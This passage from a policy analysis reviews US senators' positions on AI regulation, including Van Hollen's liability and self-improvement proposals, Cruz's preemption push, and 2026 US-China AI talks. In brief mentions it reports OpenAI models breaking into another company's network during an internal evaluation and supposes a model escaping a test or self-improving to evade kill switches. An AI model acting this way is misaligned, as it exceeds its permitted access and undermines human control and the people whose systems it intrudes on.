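The letter's signers asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models before release, lasting up to 30 days. The letter proposed no testing standard, but its nine questions suggest the signers would want a law to include published criteria for restricting a model, named officials who make the decision, a possible role for outside testers and a way for companies to appeal.

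Coons's chip bill would likewise replace an administration's discretion with rules written by Congress. The bill sets numerical limits, but the letter leaves open the harder question of how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it.

### Van Hollen's plan

Van Hollen went further in November 2026, when he challenged Schumer for majority leader. At a news conference on November 19, he called for mandatory safeguards, liability for harm caused by AI products, and changes to the Senate's procedures. "We need a Senate that's equal to the AI age," he said (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

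On the same day, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day as leader. In his letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he suggested that the Senate "consider" banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same with little human involvement. He feared that such systems could become too advanced for people to control.

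Van Hollen replied with a three-page letter dated November 22. He promised to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, form a joint committee with the House and give existing committees a larger part in oversight. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts that advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. On safety, he made three main proposals:

- Leading developers would have to submit their models and practices to independent evaluation.
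- Developers would be liable for harm from their products and for "risks created by their internal development", in words quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026).
- The law would prohibit recursive self-improvement that could allow AI agents to evade human controls such as kill switches, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

Liability for internal development would fill a gap. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during an internal evaluation, so a law covering only released products might not have applied. The threat of damages would also give companies a reason to contain models during testing.

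The ban on AI self-improvement would be much harder to write. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, including for the next generation of models. Congress would have to decide how much of that work an AI system may do before it counts as improving itself, and inspectors would need access to companies' internal research to check. Van Hollen's wording would ban only self-improvement that could let AI evade human control, not all AI-assisted AI research, so regulators would have to predict which projects carried that risk. His letter contained no bill text, cost estimate or penalties.

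Van Hollen lost the leadership race on December 1. Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Jeff Merkley, another member of the committee, had publicly supported Van Hollen. The result doesn't show much about what Democrats think of AI rules, since much of the contest was about whether the party needed a new leader after Schumer's decade in charge. The two men agree on most issues, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

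Van Hollen can still introduce his proposals as bills, but he won't control which ones reach the floor. Schumer's spokesperson said Democrats were preparing "comprehensive legislation" on AI for the new Congress but didn't say whether it would include mandatory evaluation or the ban.

### Cruz and the dispute over state laws

Cruz mainly fears that regulation will slow American developers and help China. He often compares AI to the internet of the 1990s, which he says grew faster in the United States than in Europe because Washington regulated it lightly. He also argues that companies could not easily comply with different AI rules in every state. He proposes preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

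In 2025 Cruz backed a proposal to discourage states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate version would have withheld some federal broadband money from states that enforced such laws. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. All 22 current members of the committee, including Cruz, voted to remove it. Cruz had supported the idea until a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed, so his vote is a poor guide to his views.

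That September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers ask the White House for waivers from federal regulations that get in the way of new products. A company would have to explain the risks and how it planned to reduce them. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Cruz argues that agencies wrote many rules before modern AI existed, rules that may block useful products by accident. But the public would lose some protection while a company tested whether a rule was necessary.

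In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulated AI. Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in 2026 to repeal the order. Two other Democrats on the committee, Chris Coons and Tammy Duckworth, are cosponsors. Murphy said, according to his office, that states must be able to protect families from job losses, harmful chatbots and higher utility bills. Schatz said that Congress had a responsibility to regulate AI but that states should not be punished for acting in the meantime.

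The GUARDRAILS Act would impose no duties on developers. It also would not stop Congress from preempting state laws later, so Coons can support both the bill and a federal framework for frontier models without contradicting himself.

Cruz became more open to federal rules in 2026, at least for the worst risks. He began negotiating a bill on catastrophic threats with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said he was concerned about biological and nuclear threats. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had canceled a committee vote planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

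The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of this and send government auditors to test their models. The government might also be able to block a model's release, but the company could challenge this in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

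This is a much better case for preemption than the one Cruz made in 2025. The earlier proposal would have discouraged state rules without replacing them with federal ones, while this one would give companies a single set of rules and still let the government stop a dangerous model. But if the duty of care is weak, the public could have less protection than some states already offer.

The talks had stalled by the end of September over how far the law should go and who should run the safety tests. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, released her own principles in October, which included a federal role in testing. Trump had suggested in September that he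 would not sign new AI rules, saying existing laws were enough.

In January Democrats will still be about four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, the Senate tactic of blocking a vote by extending debate. Republicans could ask for preemption in exchange for those votes. Schatz, Murphy, Coons and Duckworth would then have to decide how strong a federal law must be before they let it replace the state laws they have defended.

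## Should the United States negotiate limits on AI with China and other countries?

On September 23, 2026, a day before President Trump was due to hold talks with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier models. They wanted common standards for developing, testing and using these models. They also asked him to consider a pause in development that both countries would observe.

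The request went well beyond what the committee's ten Democrats had jointly supported in May, when they welcomed talks with Beijing but worried about what Trump might give away.

### What the senators asked for

At least two of the 17 signers, Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth, sit on the committee. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, also lists Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico as signers. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee.

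The senators listed the subjects they wanted Trump and Xi to discuss, in a passage quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*:

- standards for developing and testing models
- oversight and monitoring of models
- human control over autonomous systems
- technology for checking that both countries keep to the terms

They were especially worried about autonomous weapons, because both countries' armed forces are adding AI to drones and other unmanned systems. Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent for a rule on such weapons in November 2024, when they agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this agreement the most significant result of otherwise modest talks that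 had begun in Geneva about six months earlier. But it was a statement of intent without inspections, and it covered weapons that neither president wanted AI to control. Militaries have much stronger reasons to let drones act alone, since an enemy can jam the link to a human operator.

The senators argued that neither country's safeguards were good enough. The United States relied on voluntary testing before release. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They also wrote that talks with China should not delay stronger US rules. Van Hollen's later plan for mandatory evaluation of American models is consistent with this because it would not wait for China to act.

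A pause is their most ambitious idea and would need the most careful definition. Negotiators would have to settle which models it covered, how long it lasted and who could end it. *Politico* (2026), a Greek news report from Enikos, describes the request as a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause. A slowdown would be even harder to define.

The senators asked for a "formal agreement", which could be a treaty or an executive agreement. Republicans could block a treaty, while a later president could more easily abandon an executive agreement.

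### The comparison with Soviet arms control

In their letter, the senators compared the task to nuclear arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. They pointed out that the two governments, despite their differences, had reached agreements that included ways to verify compliance.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 supports their view. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty did not require much trust, because each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases and count missiles.

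AI models are much harder to count. A model is a set of files that a company can copy in minutes, so an inspector who watched engineers delete one could not be sure that no copies remained. Companies train models in data centers that also run ordinary services, and the two uses look alike from outside. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers, which also hold trade secrets. Limits on autonomous weapons may be even harder to check, because a drone that needs a human's permission to fire today could fire without it after a software update.

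Arms control was also slow. The first round of strategic arms talks took about two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. A former US official who worked on Russian arms control and AI policy toward China writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that AI models' hacking abilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, those abilities would double seven times during an equally long negotiation, and limits that made sense at the start could be useless by the end.

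Governments could partly verify limits on AI by monitoring hardware, because a company would struggle to hide the chips and electricity it uses to train a frontier model. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centers and check how they were being used. That might be enough to verify a pause in the largest training runs. These inspections would not show whether a company had tested a model honestly, and they would become less reliable as engineers learned to train strong models with fewer chips.

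Verification matters most for the pause. The United States would keep its lead in the most capable models if both countries paused, but would lose it by complying while China secretly continued. The senators included verification in their list of subjects, so they saw the problem, but they left the solution to negotiators.

### Murphy's case for international rules

In February 2026, Chris Murphy argued for international cooperation on AI regulation at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He spoke on a panel with academics, European officials and a Google executive.

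In his office's *Murphy In Munich On AI*, Senator Murphy said governments should work "together or separately" on rules to stop AI from destroying jobs so fast that politics breaks down. He said the rules should also limit the damage to human relationships that he had warned of in Paris. He defined victory as "preventing the worst, more so than capturing the best".

Murphy blamed the lack of international cooperation on AI and technology companies, which he said were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on American politics to destroy any enthusiasm for regulation. He argued that without public demand for rules, no president would prioritize raising them with China or allies.

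Trump raised AI with Xi twice in the following seven months, so industry spending did not keep the subject off the agenda. But Murphy was talking about regulation, and his argument is stronger there. In a September speech to the United Nations, Trump rejected the idea of a global body to govern AI, according to Enikos. He said the United States was ahead and that he would not stifle the technology.

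Murphy's examples of easy first steps were watermarks on AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots. Congress could require both without any other country's agreement, so they do little to support his case for cooperation. A stronger argument would be that governments hesitate to slow job losses if they think a rival will gain from it. An agreement could remove that fear, but only if it covered how companies use AI as well as how they build it. Van Hollen's letter was mostly about attacks and accidents.

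### The May summit and the committee's Democrats

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US officials said they wanted to see whether to set up a channel of communication on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The Wire China cites unconfirmed American reports that the planned topics were unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by terrorists, criminals, and other non-state actors.

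The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, set out the case for talks. It said American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. People could misuse either country's models to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. After the summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

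All ten Democrats on the committee responded in a joint statement on May 15. They welcomed the plan to discuss keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors and asked the administration for a briefing, but warned that safety talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". They accused the administration of approving, and apparently encouraging, sales of advanced AI chips to the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, which they said had direct ties to China's military. They called for strict enforcement of export controls and for closing the loopholes that let chips and chipmaking equipment reach Beijing.

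One of the statement's five paragraphs was about AI. The senators gave more space to Taiwan, Iran, Ukraine and trade, and they complained that Trump had not agreed with allies on an approach before his trip.

The statement is good evidence that the committee's Democrats accept talks about a shared threat from terrorists or criminals, but weak evidence that they would accept limits on American developers, which Van Hollen and Duckworth later requested in September. House Democrats also pressed for more diplomacy before the second summit. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced a September 18 letter calling for sustained talks on AI safety.

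### What the September summit produced

Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, but Trump now uses the term for AI in general. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, simply calls the subject artificial intelligence. Both governments said the next meeting would take place by the end of November.

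Berkowitz noted that the governments did not settle which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's July accident shows why those details matter. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate. A quick message could prevent that, but the US government would first have to find out what had happened and be willing to admit it.

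The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The senators got the high-level discussion they wanted, but the governments announced no testing standards, verification measures or pause.

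Their letter probably had little influence on the result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Reuters had reported plans for an AI dialogue in July, according to Asia Times.

### Republican views of the talks

Steve Daines, a Montana Republican on the committee, praised the summit while it was under way. He said it was important for Trump and Xi to work together constructively because their countries are the largest military powers and the leading competitors in AI. He called the relationship "too big to fail", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). But he also wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he thought it was ahead of China in the capabilities of advanced models but behind in putting AI to use.

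Daines spoke before the White House announced the AI dialogue, so he was supporting engagement in general. Common testing rules could fit with his wish for the United States to stay ahead, if they bound both countries equally. A pause would be harder for him to accept, because he believes China already makes better use of existing models.

Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons were more guarded before the May summit. On May 1 they announced a resolution on the threat from China that called for maintaining American leadership in AI, strengthening deterrence in Asia and supporting allies. Coons said its message to Trump was to "remember who Xi Jinping and the PRC are" (Senator Coons's office, 2026). Two weeks later Coons signed the statement welcoming AI talks, so Ricketts's sponsorship of the resolution does not necessarily mean he opposes them.

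Some Republicans outside the committee share the concern about dangerous models. In a May letter, Jim Banks, who wrote two of the chip bills, commended administration officials for managing the new security threats from advanced AI (Senator Banks's office, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). Senators like him could matter if a treaty ever came to a vote, but being worried about Chinese models does not mean they would agree to limits on American ones.

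Only Democrats sent the September letter on AI, but a separate appeal to Trump that week was bipartisan. Republican Ted Cruz joined Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats on the committee, in asking Trump to press Xi to release imprisoned pastors and members of religious minorities.

### Do chip controls make an agreement harder?

The committee's Democrats want to deny China advanced chips, and some also want an agreement with it. Warren supported both on the same day in September, when she signed Van Hollen's letter and appeared at a news conference with Chuck Schumer. Roll Call reported that Schumer said there that Trump "must draw a hard line" on AI technology.

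Supporters of combining talks with pressure think the pressure helps negotiators. The former official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations recommends targeted talks alongside maximum pressure. Senator Coons's office acknowledged in *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026) that China wants the controls loosened. The United States therefore has something to offer. A country short of chips may also have more reason to accept limits on models it would struggle to build.

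However, export controls only give the United States leverage if it is willing to relax them, and in 2025 Coons and his colleagues complained that Trump was using them as concessions in trade talks. A senator could consistently oppose relaxing the controls in exchange for soybean purchases but support doing so in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centers. So far, their chip bill makes no exception for an inspection deal.

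The opposing argument is that controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. Beijing could easily see a proposal to pause as another way to keep China behind, especially when it comes from the country in the lead. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators also say further restrictions will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, American leverage will shrink the longer negotiations take.

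Recent events weaken the argument about trust. Beijing protested in July when Congress advanced three chip measures, but two months later Xi agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. The Cold War is also a precedent, and a better one here than for verification. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the decades when they negotiated arms treaties with Moscow.

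China also has its own reasons to make a narrow deal. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought Beijing had a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But the contributor also thought China saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it would probably speed up their development while writing rules for them. That makes an agreement on incidents much more likely than a pause.

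Chip controls could also make a pause harder to negotiate and verify. American companies could build tracking into the chips they sell that could help inspectors check what Chinese data centers were doing. If China had to rely entirely on its own chips, the United States would know less about how many it had and where they were. A negotiator might want to offer limited chip sales in return for inspections, but the SAFE Chips Act would rule out sales above its limits for at least 30 months.
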